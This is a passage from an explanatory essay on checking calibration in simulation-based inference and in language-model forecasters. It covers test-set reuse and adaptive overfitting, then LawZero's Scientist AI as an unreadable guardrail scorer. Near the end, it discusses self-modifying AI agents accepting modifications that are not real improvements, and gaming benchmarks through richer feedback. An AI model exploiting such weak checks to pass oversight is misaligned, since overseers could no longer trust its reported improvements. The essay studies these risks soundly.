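All the robust methods did worse than ordinary NPE when the prior was wrong. Elsemüller and colleagues had predicted this, because ignoring data that conflict with the model leaves less information to correct a bad prior. In the Gaussian example, a method that treated x = 4 as a corrupted version of x = 2 would move the posterior's centre from 2 to 1. That is closer to the correct centre if the noise is wrong (0.8) but further from it if the prior is wrong (3.2). *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based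 Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) reported that an MMD method could handle a shifted prior. Elsemüller and colleagues could not replicate this, and point out that the result was based on a single observation.

The standard diagnostics also failed in some cases. In a simpler Gaussian problem with a wrong noise level, the classifier method performed very badly on the mismatched data but well on simulated data, so tests on simulated data would not have revealed the failure. On the digits, the strongest MMD penalty reduced the distance between real and simulated summaries to zero by removing all the information from them. A user who checked only that distance would have concluded that the alignment was perfect. Elsemüller and colleagues therefore recommend also checking whether the adapted network's posterior predictions fit the real data better than those of ordinary NPE.

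### Calibrating on real cases with known answers

Real observations with independently measured parameters provide direct evidence about coverage. In the Gaussian example with doubled noise, 95% regions would miss the true parameter in about 11 of 50 such cases, instead of the expected two or three. The same cases could be used to set a conformal cut-off, and its coverage guarantee would be valid if they are exchangeable with future observations. Widening the regions to x/2 ± 2.19 would restore 95% coverage on average, but coverage would be 99% at x = 0 and 87% at x = 4, because the centres would still be wrong.

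RoPE, a method from 2025, tries to correct the posterior itself. Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, describe how it works:

1. For each real observation with known parameters, run the simulator at those parameters to get a simulated counterpart.
2. Adjust the summary network until real observations and their counterparts have similar summaries.
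3. Match a batch of new real observations to fresh simulations by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance between summaries.
4. For each new observation, average the network's posteriors for the simulations matched to it.

*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) identifies an assumption behind RoPE, which is that a real observation contains no further information about the parameters once its simulated counterpart is known. RoPE's posterior for one observation can also change with the other observations in its batch. Senouf and colleagues remove this dependence on the batch by training a network to do the matching, which requires a large pool of additional real observations without known parameters. Their method matched or outperformed RoPE on their benchmarks.

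Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, report mixed results for RoPE. Their implementation of RoPE broke down on SLCP when the batches were small. But it did better than their own method on an epidemic model with weekend reporting delays, a mismatch that RoPE could learn from the labelled cases.

Labelled cases can also be unrepresentative. In a study of real stars, Carzon and colleagues trained a network on a biased selection from two catalogues. In large parts of the parameter space, its 90% regions almost never contained the stars' true properties. Calibration with FreB brought coverage to about 90% throughout the space, but it requires calibration stars with the same likelihood as the target stars. Stellar streams can't be calibrated this way at present, because nobody has independently measured the mass of a dark matter particle.

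## Can calibration be checked when no prior over theories is known?

Every calibration check so far starts by drawing the truth from a stated prior. Scientists can write down such a prior for a particle's mass or for a short list of simulators. But nobody can draw the true theory of nature at random from all the theories that people might express in words or code, so expected coverage is undefined for a scorer of such theories. A tester can still choose a distribution over theories and run the check, but the result holds only for that distribution. Confidence sets from the Neyman construction need no prior, but they need a simulator for every candidate theory, and a theory stated in words doesn't include one.

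### How a changed prior breaks calibration

The earlier example, in which two theories predict x = 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, shows how much the choice matters. The table lists how often the first theory is true after each reading when the tester changes the mix of true theories but the scorer still assumes equal priors.

| Share of test cases in which the first theory is true | True after x = 1 (scorer states 73%) | True after x = 0 (scorer states 22%) | Expected calibration error |
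|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 73% | 22% | 0 |
| 90% | 96% | 72% | 0.30 |

The same scorer is perfectly calibrated in one row and badly miscalibrated in the other two. Its Bayes factors, 2.67 after x = 1 and 0.29 after x = 0, are correct in all three because they depend only on what each theory predicts. With a 10% prior, the posterior odds after x = 1 are 2.67 × 1/9, which gives the 23% in the table. A tester with both simulators can therefore check the Bayes factors without a prior over theories, but not the posterior probabilities.

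Something similar seems to have happened in a real test of language models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as "drug D increases the activity of gene G in cell line C". The model reads up to 16 related experimental results and gives a probability that a hidden measurement supports the hypothesis. Only about 9% of the drug measurements are significant, but half the test hypotheses are true by design. If a forecaster calibrated at a 9% base rate gave a set of hypotheses a 20% probability, about 72% of them would be true in the balanced test.

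The models did state probabilities that were too low. For Claude Opus 5, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 33 percentage points on the drug data and 31 on gene-knockout data, where positive results are similarly rare. The gap was only 8 points on a catalogue of genetic associations, which consists mostly of positive results. This suggests that the models' priors caused much of the error. They probably weren't the only cause, because telling the models to assume a 50% prior improved calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

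### Inventing a prior over theories

One substitute for a known prior is a synthetic one. The tester writes a grammar that generates programs at random, treats each program as a true theory, runs it to produce data, and gives the data to the scorer. All the earlier checks then apply. The best-known prior of this kind is the universal prior, which gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so simpler theories start with higher probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this prior as a general solution to the problem of confirming scientific laws.

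However, the length of a theory depends on the programming language. If one language needs ten more bits than another to express a theory, the theory's prior weight is 1,024 times lower under the first language. The universal prior also can't be computed exactly, so testers must use restricted grammars, and those restrictions become part of the prior.

In the treatise's example, every raven seen so far is black. One scorer starts with a uniform prior over the proportion of ravens that are black. It gives zero probability to the law "all ravens are black", because the law is a single point in a continuous range, and the probability stays at zero however many black ravens are seen. Another scorer gives the law a prior of 50% and spreads the rest uniformly over the possible proportions. After 100 black ravens, it gives the law about 99%. Each scorer is calibrated if the tester draws the true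 proportion from that scorer's own prior.

A language model can also act as a prior over theories, as in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, where it writes the candidate simulators. A tester could ask the model for a simulator, generate data from it, and check whether the scorer recovers the source with the right probabilities. But this prior depends on the prompt, which in that study stated a preference for simple models and asked for at least one minimal candidate. According to the study, all its test problems were of kinds familiar to language models, so they provide no evidence about theories unlike those in the training data.

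A closed set of hypotheses avoids some of these difficulties. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) uses published tables that list how well every neural network in a small design space performs. With these tables, Yang and Shi could check all 1,740 claims of a certain form, such as "this change helps more when that condition holds", and found that 198 (11%) were true. A panel of language models gave each claim a probability, and Yang and Shi calibrated these probabilities against the truth of all the claims.

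Even so, the panel's probabilities were too low for claims proposed by another model. When Claude Sonnet proposed ten claims directly, about 79% were true. When it drafted 30 and kept ten, 83% were true, and the excess of true claims over the number implied by the panel's probabilities rose by 1.77 per run. A scorer can thus be calibrated over all possible claims and still underestimate the probability of those a good scientist would propose.

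### Reporting a range of priors

A scorer could instead report how its answer changes over a range of priors. After a single reading of x = 1, priors from 10% to 90% give the first theory a posterior between 23% and 96%, which is too wide to be much use. More evidence narrows the range. If 16 out of 20 independent readings are 1, the Bayes factor is about 44,000, and any prior above 1% gives a posterior above 99.7%. But a prior of one in a million still gives a posterior of only 4%.

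With repeatable measurements, more data will eventually settle disagreements that come from different priors, provided nobody starts with a prior of zero. For broad explanatory theories, the evidence may be a few unrepeatable observations, and reasonable people's priors can differ by large factors. Reporting the range of posteriors from these priors shows how much of the conclusion comes from the evidence, but it isn't a check of calibration, because it doesn't identify which prior matches the world.

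In Yang and Shi's study, for example, the benefit of drafting and selecting claims held under 14 ways of calibrating the panel and with eight different panels. However, the same claims recurred across runs. Once Yang and Shi allowed for this, the benefit measured against Sonnet's own prior was no longer statistically significant, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.19.

### Theories nobody has proposed

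Any prior over a list of theories also has to leave some probability for the hypothesis that all of them are false, which philosophers call the catch-all. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that the catch-all deserves a substantial probability in fundamental science. In his reading of history, scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories that the evidence of the time supported equally well, and later scientists accepted some of those alternatives. He concludes that we should expect today's best theories to have such unconceived alternatives too, and that we should therefore withhold belief from those theories.

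The catch-all's likelihood is even harder to choose than its prior, because nobody knows what theories nobody has formulated would predict. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 20% and the two theories have 40% each. After observing x = 1, the first theory's posterior is 73% if the catch-all rules out x = 1 and 50% if it makes x = 1 certain. Between these extremes, the catch-all's own posterior ranges from 0 to 31%.

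Even a catch-all theory with a small prior helps a great deal when someone can specify its predictions. In the earlier example where both theories were wrong, x = 1 had a true probability of 0.56, and 100 readings often made one of the wrong theories look nearly certain. If we add a catch-all with a prior of 1% that treats every frequency of x = 1 as equally likely, and 56 of the 100 readings are 1, the catch-all's posterior is above 99.9%. This works because yes-or-no readings leave so few possibilities that the catch-all can cover them all. We have no comparable way to list everything that a future theory of dark matter might predict.

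*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) assesses supersymmetry, the theory that each known particle has a heavier partner, along with grand unified theories, which merge the fundamental forces. For each piece of evidence that these theories could explain, it adds a hypothesis that some other viable theory explains that evidence. The model therefore includes unknown theories explicitly, but its probabilities come from judgement, and it assumes that the added hypotheses are mostly independent of the main ones.

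We also need a rule for updating the probabilities when someone proposes a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn take the new theory's probability out of the catch-all and keep the ratios among the old theories fixed. If two theories have 50% and 30% and the catch-all has 20%, a new theory might get 15%, which leaves the catch-all with 5% and doesn't change the older two. They represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments because no single number is justified. The rule keeps the probabilities consistent, but we can't use it to check whether 20% was the right amount to set aside.

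A failure to find alternative theories might justify assigning a small probability to the catch-all. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) discusses this argument and its main weakness, which is that scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough. The strength of the argument depends on how good the search was. Suppose we start at 50% that no alternative exists. If a search would find an existing alternative 90% of the time, finding none raises this to 91%. If it would succeed only 40% of the time, the result is 63%. A tester could estimate the success rate for a language model by hiding known theories and counting how many it reinvents, but the model may have read about those theories in training.

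### Scoring predictions instead of theories

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a source of probabilities by its forecasts of observations. His approach, called prequential (from "predictive" and "sequential"), needs no distribution over true theories. At each step, the forecaster states a probability for the next observation, and the tester then records the forecast and the outcome. *Prequential probability* (2009) explains Dawid's principle that the test should use only these forecasts and outcomes, not the method that produced the forecasts. A tester can therefore apply it to a neural network whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

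The calibration of rain forecasts can be checked without knowing the true distribution of weather systems. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) describes 2,820 rain forecasts by a forecaster in Chicago between 1972 and 1976, each rounded to a multiple of 10%. It rained about as often as the forecasts stated.

For theories, a natural score is the log loss added up over all observations:

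S = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The probabilities multiply to give the theory's marginal likelihood for the whole sequence, so the difference between two theories' scores is the log of their Bayes factor. Prequential scoring can therefore compare theories without a prior over them, but the priors over each theory's parameters still matter, mostly in the first few forecasts. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* compares the approach with cross-validation and points out that in prequential scoring the tester scores each outcome exactly once and never uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones.

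The approach can reveal that a theory is missing from the list, which a reliability diagram for the listed theories can't do. Suppose the true probability of x = 1 is 0.56, so we would expect 56 ones in the next 100 readings. If the posterior has settled on the second theory, the scorer forecasts x = 1 with a probability of about 0.3, or about 30 ones, and 56 is nearly six standard errors above that. If the posterior has settled on the first theory, the forecast is 80 ones, and 56 is six standard errors below that.

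But good forecasts don't establish that the probabilities assigned to the theories are right. After 100 black ravens, a forecaster that gives zero probability to the law that all ravens are black puts the chance that the next raven is black at 99.0%. A forecaster that gives the law 99% probability puts that chance at 99.99%. Another 100 black ravens would shift the odds between these forecasters by only a factor of two, despite their disagreement about the law. Two theories that make identical predictions will always have the same score, even if their mechanisms differ.

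More data may not show why forecasts work. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) cites a result that any two forecasters who are calibrated to the same sequence, in Dawid's demanding sense, must eventually agree on their forecasts. They can still disagree about why those forecasts work. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) adds that good prequential calibration doesn't imply that the forecasts come from a single coherent set of probabilities. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls his principle "rather vague" and admits he is as confused about it as when he introduced it.

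A theory written in words usually doesn't give numerical probabilities, so someone has to convert it into forecasts. A bad score could then come from a flaw in the theory or a mistake in the conversion.

### Testing on questions that science has resolved

A large archive of resolved scientific questions could partly make up for the missing prior. If future questions resemble the archived ones, the share of past hypotheses that proved true can serve as a prior for them. Cai and colleagues make a related point about hierarchical models, in which data from many groups can determine the distribution the groups come from. To check calibration on the archive, the tester gives the scorer only what people knew before each answer was known, then compares its probabilities with the outcomes.

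Leakage is a danger because a language model may have been trained on the answer. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, used only experiments published after March 2025, later than the training data of the models they tested, and disabled web search. This precaution may not work for newer models, which can train on the same papers. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, ran new experiments instead, so there were no published results to train on.

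In the genetic part of Igoe and colleagues' benchmark, 53% of the test measurements had appeared as evidence somewhere in the training set. Removing the affected cases hardly changed the scores, and those cases were easier even for models that hadn't trained on the benchmark. But leakage can also be indirect, because neighbouring genetic variants are often inherited together and one variant's result can reveal another's. One of their trained models gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it was given any evidence.

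Selection is harder to fix. Questions get resolved when someone can afford a decisive experiment and publishes the result, and benchmark designers then select from the resolved questions. Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas to worsen a program's score as often as ideas to improve it, so their mix of outcomes differs from that of ordinary research. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) samples 3,000 questions from over 600,000 resolved prediction markets and compares the scores with base rates. Without this comparison, a forecaster can look good because most of the questions have the same answer. If 5% of questions resolve as "yes", always forecasting 5% gives a mean squared error of 0.0475.

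### How well calibrated are language models?

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Igoe and colleagues used it on 6,000 test hypotheses. They queried the two commercial models in July 2026 and also trained an open model, Ibis0, with proper scoring rules.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Chance of ranking a true hypothesis above a false one | Average calibration gap |
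|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | 26 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 24 points |
| Ibis0, stating a probability in text | 0.193 | 77% | 3 points |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.177 | 82% | 7 points |

The commercial models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which hypotheses were likelier, but they were so poorly calibrated that predicting 50% every time scored better. Training corrected most of the miscalibration.

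Sehwag and colleagues found a different failure in 15 somewhat older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, the models predicted 14% to 26% of outcomes correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered very predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever confidence they stated.

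Newer models do fairly well at predicting machine-learning experiments. Bansal and colleagues asked five of them how 269 changes to a program would affect its score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time and had an R² of 0.49, so its predictions shared about half their variance with the outcomes. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time and had an R² of 0.13.

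The five models' predictions were somewhat too extreme. Regressing actual changes on predicted changes gives a slope of 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the others, so actual changes differed less, on average, than the predictions implied. Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that all five models underestimate large effects, because regressing predicted changes on actual changes gave a slope of only 0.61 for Opus 5.5. But that slope would be below 1 even for an ideal forecaster with incomplete information, because its forecasts average over what it doesn't know. With an R² of 0.49, an ideal forecaster would have a slope of 0.49.

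*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* also reports overestimation. It compares GPT-4's predictions with 469 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States, and the predicted effects were systematically too large. The predictions still correlated strongly with the real effects, about as well as pooled human forecasts did, and the correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended.

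### From resolvable questions to explanations

All these studies use questions about measured outcomes. An explanatory question, such as why a drug changes a gene's activity, may never get a definitive answer. We therefore know little about whether calibration carries over from one kind of question to the other. The closest evidence is on whether it carries over between fields.

Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier version of Ibis0 on two of their three biological fields and tested it on the third. It kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Its Brier scores in the unfamiliar fields were 0.234, 0.254 and 0.299, which are about the same as or worse than the score from always answering 50%.

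Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may have transferred because half the hypotheses were true in every field. A model that learned to keep its probabilities centred on 50% would look calibrated in any balanced test. But if only one in ten proposed explanations is true, those it rates at 50% could be true just 10% of the time.

Learning how far to move in response to evidence might transfer better, because a Bayes factor doesn't depend on the base rate. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's log odds with the change that the outcomes justified. All the models updated too far. The open model's updates were about eight times too large before training. After training, the version that states probabilities in text made updates of close to the right size. The classifier had the best Brier score, but its updates were still more than twice the justified size. The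 transfer test didn't measure the size of updates, so it is unclear whether this skill transfers even to another field of biology.

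## Does a calibration test keep its value once it has been used to choose a model?

The usual guarantees of a calibration test apply to an estimator that the researcher fixed before running the test. But researchers often adjust architectures, stopping times and ensembles until the coverage plot looks right, and then publish that plot. Suppose they try 20 candidates, all miscalibrated, and each has a 10% chance of passing. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

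1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A pass is very weak evidence of calibration when the test has been used to choose among many candidates. If a calibrated candidate passes 95% of the time and a miscalibrated one passes 10% of the time, a pass by a single candidate multiplies the odds that it is calibrated by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. If 20 candidates are either all calibrated or all miscalibrated, learning that at least one passed multiplies the odds that they are calibrated by only about 1.1.

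In their cosmology study of f_NL, Alokda and colleagues ran 300 tuning trials and kept the settings with the smallest SBC deviation. They apparently made the published rank histograms from the same 200 validation simulations they had used for tuning. If a network's 95% regions really have 90% coverage, there is a 0.8% chance that its measured coverage on 200 test cases will be 95% or more. With 300 independent networks like this, there is a 91% chance that at least one will reach 95%. The effect of selection in this study was probably much smaller, because the trials varied only four training settings and similar networks tend to pass or fail together.

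### Luck and blind spots

Part of the chosen model's good result is luck with a finite test set, and testing on fresh simulations removes that luck. On 5,000 new cases, the lucky candidate's measured coverage would return to about 90%, nearly 12 standard errors below 95%. If one simulation takes a second, those cases take under an hour and a half. For the galaxy-clustering simulator, which needs 5,000 CPU hours per run, even 200 new cases would take a million CPU hours.

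Fresh simulations don't help when the search has selected a model whose errors the test can't detect. Suppose a researcher has to choose between three estimators for the running Gaussian example:

| Estimator | Expected coverage of its 95% region | Average log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly too narrow, N(x/2, 0.4) | 92% | 1.09 |
| Prior, N(0, 1) | 95% | 1.42 |
| Wrong sign but very wide, N(−x/2, 5/2) | 95% | 1.88 |

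Someone who chooses by coverage will reject the first estimator, although it is by far the best. More simulations make this mistake more likely, because the first estimator will sometimes get the better coverage result by chance with 200 test cases, but almost never with 5,000. The chosen estimator will pass the same test again on any number of new simulations.

Networks that pass the same tests can also produce different posteriors. Alokda and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the power spectrum. All three passed SBC and TARP, but the widths of their posteriors typically differed by up to 10–25%.

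### Why adaptive reuse is harder to correct for

Testing many candidates on one test set does little harm if the researcher fixes them all in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured coverages of k such candidates all lie within

√( ln(2k/β) / (2n) )

of their true values with probability at least 1 − β, where n is the number of test cases. For n = 5,000 and β = 5%, this is 1.9 percentage points for one candidate, 2.6 for 20 and 3.3 for 1,000. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this case with adaptive analysis, in which the experimenter sees the earlier models' test results before designing the next one. Each new model then depends on the test set, and the inequality no longer applies.

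*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the error can get. The paper describes a simulation with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on fresh data. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the test set and 50% on fresh data. Each chance correlation was tiny, but the analyst had used the test set to select 500 attributes whose correlations also held there, and their combined effect raised the test accuracy.

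Their remedy is a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the test set:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, and the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the test set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training average.
3. Otherwise it returns the test average plus random noise, and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

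Most answers therefore reveal very little about the test set, and the noise hides the influence of any single test case. Dwork and colleagues prove that, until the budget runs out, the answers to m adaptive questions all stay within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β if n is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min( B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) )

The first factor is roughly the number of cases needed to answer m questions fixed in advance. So the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as few of them reveal a gap between the training and test averages.

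Coverage at one level is an average of zeros and ones, so the theorem applies to it. Coverage on the training set is often too high as a first guess, but the proof allows others, so a tester could use the stated level instead. The largest deviation of an SBC curve from the diagonal isn't an average, but changing one of the n test cases moves it by at most 1/n, and the approach extends to statistics with this property. The log score has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it unless the tester caps the score.

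The constants make the guarantee impractical for most SBI studies. By my calculation from the theorem, keeping 20 coverage estimates within 5 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million test cases, even with B = 1. Using a fresh test set for each estimate would take about 27,000 in total. Reusing one test set requires fewer cases only with more than roughly 3,000 candidates. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and 10,000 test cases were enough to prevent overfitting.

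### Revealing only pass or fail

A simpler protection is to tell the researcher only whether each candidate passed. Dwork and colleagues prove that if any fixed bad candidate would pass with probability at most β, an adaptively chosen one passes with probability at most β times the number of possible answer histories. If the researcher stops at the first pass, there is only one possible history before each attempt, in which every earlier candidate failed. The probability that a bad candidate passes in 20 attempts is then at most 20β, so keeping β to 0.25% limits it to at most 5%. If the tester reports coverage to the nearest percentage point, there are up to 101 possible answers each time, and the bound becomes useless within a few rounds.

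Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend this idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and continue after each success. If p modifications have already passed before round t, and each round has K candidates, their method allows each comparison an error probability of

α / [ t(t + 1) (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

where α is the total allowed risk and C(t − 1, p) counts the ways the p successes could have fallen among the earlier rounds. They tested it on a classification task with 200 rounds and up to eight candidates per round. Under the methods that current systems use, up to 20.7% of accepted modifications were not real improvements. With their method none were, and final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

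Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proves that answers remain representative without added noise if each one uses a random subsample of the data and reveals only a few bits.

### How much reuse has mattered in practice

Reusing test sets in machine learning has often done less harm than theorists feared. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle competitions, in which contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout, while a private part determines the winner. Public and private scores agreed closely, and even among the best submissions they typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar result for ImageNet, a heavily reused image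 benchmark. The models' ranking hardly changed when researchers collected new test images.

I think this is only partly reassuring for calibration tests. A ranking of models can be correct even if every score is too optimistic, but a coverage plot is supposed to give the actual coverage. The Kaggle test sets were also mostly large. The three accuracy competitions with clear discrepancies each had a public test set of only 90 cases, data from only seven people, or public and private test data from different distributions. Coverage tests for slow simulators often have just 100 to 200 cases.

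Automated tuning has produced larger effects. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next settings. Across 29 two-class problems, the models that Bayesian optimization selected after 250 trials were on average 3.3 percentage points less accurate on new data than on the validation set. Later trials overfitted significantly more than earlier ones in 25 of those problems, but in only 3 of 16 regression problems. Bayesian optimization still found better models than random search.

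An optimistic score doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs that had found at least a small real improvement. In about 60% of them, further tuning never replaced a model with one that was worse on new data. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default settings.

One proposed explanation for the mild effects is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best score, so they learn little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when there are many criteria. With one criterion, the test set size needed to track the best of k models grows only with log k. If users can weight the criteria as they like, the required size can grow with √k in the worst case, even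 when the number of criteria is only proportional to log k. In simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, an attacker who saw results on several criteria falsely took first place in 95% of trials, compared with 49% for one who saw only overall records.

Coverage plots also involve many criteria, such as several stated coverage levels for each parameter. Neighbouring levels are strongly correlated, so the effective number of criteria is smaller than the number checked. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary model development.

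### Training directly on coverage

A coverage penalty is the extreme case of this selection, because every training step adjusts the network's weights to improve coverage. Repeating the test on fresh simulations can still show whether the improvement carries over to new data, but it won't reveal the kinds of error that the test can't detect.

To avoid "accidental overfitting to the evaluation metric", Falkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage differently in their final test than in their penalty, computing the highest-density regions explicitly instead of estimating coverage from a few samples. This guards against a network that exploits errors in the training estimate, but both measurements miss the same problems, so the log scores are still needed. Falkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the smallest penalty weight that makes the network conservative, so the coverage results used to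 choose the weight can't also serve as the final test.

### Safeguards for the final test

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If the simulator is fast, researchers can wait to generate the final test cases until they have frozen the model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires this order for its guarantee and also divides the allowed error among all candidates. When simulation is slow, researchers have to set the final cases aside before tuning begins. If the model fails and they return to tuning, those cases become part of the tuning data, and the next final test needs new ones.

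Such a test is impossible once all the data has been released. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics challenge whose organisers eventually published all 818,238 simulated events. Later users got more data, but the organisers had no unreleased data left for an independent check of overfitting.

The final test should also include a diagnostic that was not used for tuning. After tuning by SBC, this could be a comparison of log scores, a classifier trained to tell true values from posterior draws, or coverage at fixed true values. TARP was a weak second check in the cosmology study because Alokda and colleagues applied it to the same 200 simulations and drew the reference points from the prior, which would let even an estimator that ignores the data pass. They found the problems with new simulations at f_NL = 0, which tested something different.

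Researchers should record every candidate model they tried, including the ones they discarded, so that readers can correct for the search. The usual correction for multiple tests would make it easier for a bad model to pass. An ordinary calibration test assumes that the model is calibrated and rejects that assumption only if there is enough evidence against it, and the correction would require stronger evidence because there were 300 tests.

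The tester should instead require evidence that coverage is good enough, for example that the 95% regions have at least 93% coverage. If the measured coverage is 95%, about 440 test cases are enough to show this for one candidate at the 5% significance level. With 300 candidates, dividing the 5% equally among them means that each needs about 2,100 cases. This correction is valid if the researcher fixed the candidates in advance, or if the only test result the researcher saw before the first pass was that each earlier candidate had failed.

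Finally, an outside tester can run the test. They need only the simulator, the prior and the frozen network, and can keep the true parameter values secret. Kaggle works in a similar way, since contestants submit predictions without knowing the answers. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) suggests that the public scores help contestants notice when they are overfitting their own validation data. It describes the result as a four-way split into training data, validation data, a second validation set that returns only a summary score, and a final test set. An outside tester who runs the same SBC code as the developers will miss the same kinds of errors, so the tester should choose the diagnostic and keep it secret until the developers have frozen the network.

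## How far can passing these checks certify a scorer that nobody can read?

Calibration tests matter most when there is no other way to judge a scorer's probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, which would state theories about the world and give them probabilities. It would be non-agentic, meaning it would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its probabilities would have to be right for scientists to use it in research, or for developers to use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

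### Readable theories, unreadable scores

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories as statements of cause and effect and weights each one by its prior times its likelihood. A neural network, called the inference machine, then answers questions by approximating an average over the theories. People should be able to read the theories, but Bengio and colleagues expect that the network's direct answers "will generally remain uninterpretable".

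The network may also have to score the theories. A theory usually describes only some aspects of the world, so calculating its likelihood would mean summing over everything it leaves out. The 2025 paper therefore suggests that the inference machine could estimate the likelihoods itself. These estimates would be too low for theories whose predictions take a lot of computation. For a large molecule, an approximate chemical theory could outscore quantum physics because the network can't work out what quantum physics predicts.

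LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded to build the system, has since revised the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that could help explain the answer, but the Predictor assigns their probabilities too.

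Suppose the Explainer breaks an argument into three steps, and the Predictor gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier steps hold. The whole argument then has a probability of 0.50, but if the correct numbers were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it would be 0.34. A reader can follow the argument and check the multiplication, but can't see why the network gave the first step 0.9 rather than 0.8.

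LawZero describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". That fairly describes the goal for the explanations, but it fits the numbers much less well. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that the part that generates explanations doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a neutral estimator will evaluate whatever it produces. Trust in the system then depends entirely on the estimator, which nobody can read.

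A tester can check whether the probabilities are consistent without knowing any answers, for example by checking that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. But the two scorers in the raven example were both consistent, even though one was nearly certain of the law and the other ruled it out. To find out whether the probabilities are right, a tester has to compare them with known answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system is still under development, so what follows is about what such tests could show.

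### What a pass establishes

Passing a calibration test shows only that the scorer's average error on the chosen test quantity is probably below some bound for cases drawn from the tested distribution. With 5,000 simulated cases and a scorer fixed in advance, the measured coverage is probably within about 2 percentage points of the true value. If the scorer is judging theories, the tester must also invent the distribution, because no prior over theories is known.

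An average says little about rare cases. Suppose two scorers give identical answers except in a region of the data that has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that 5,000 random test cases all miss this region is

(1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

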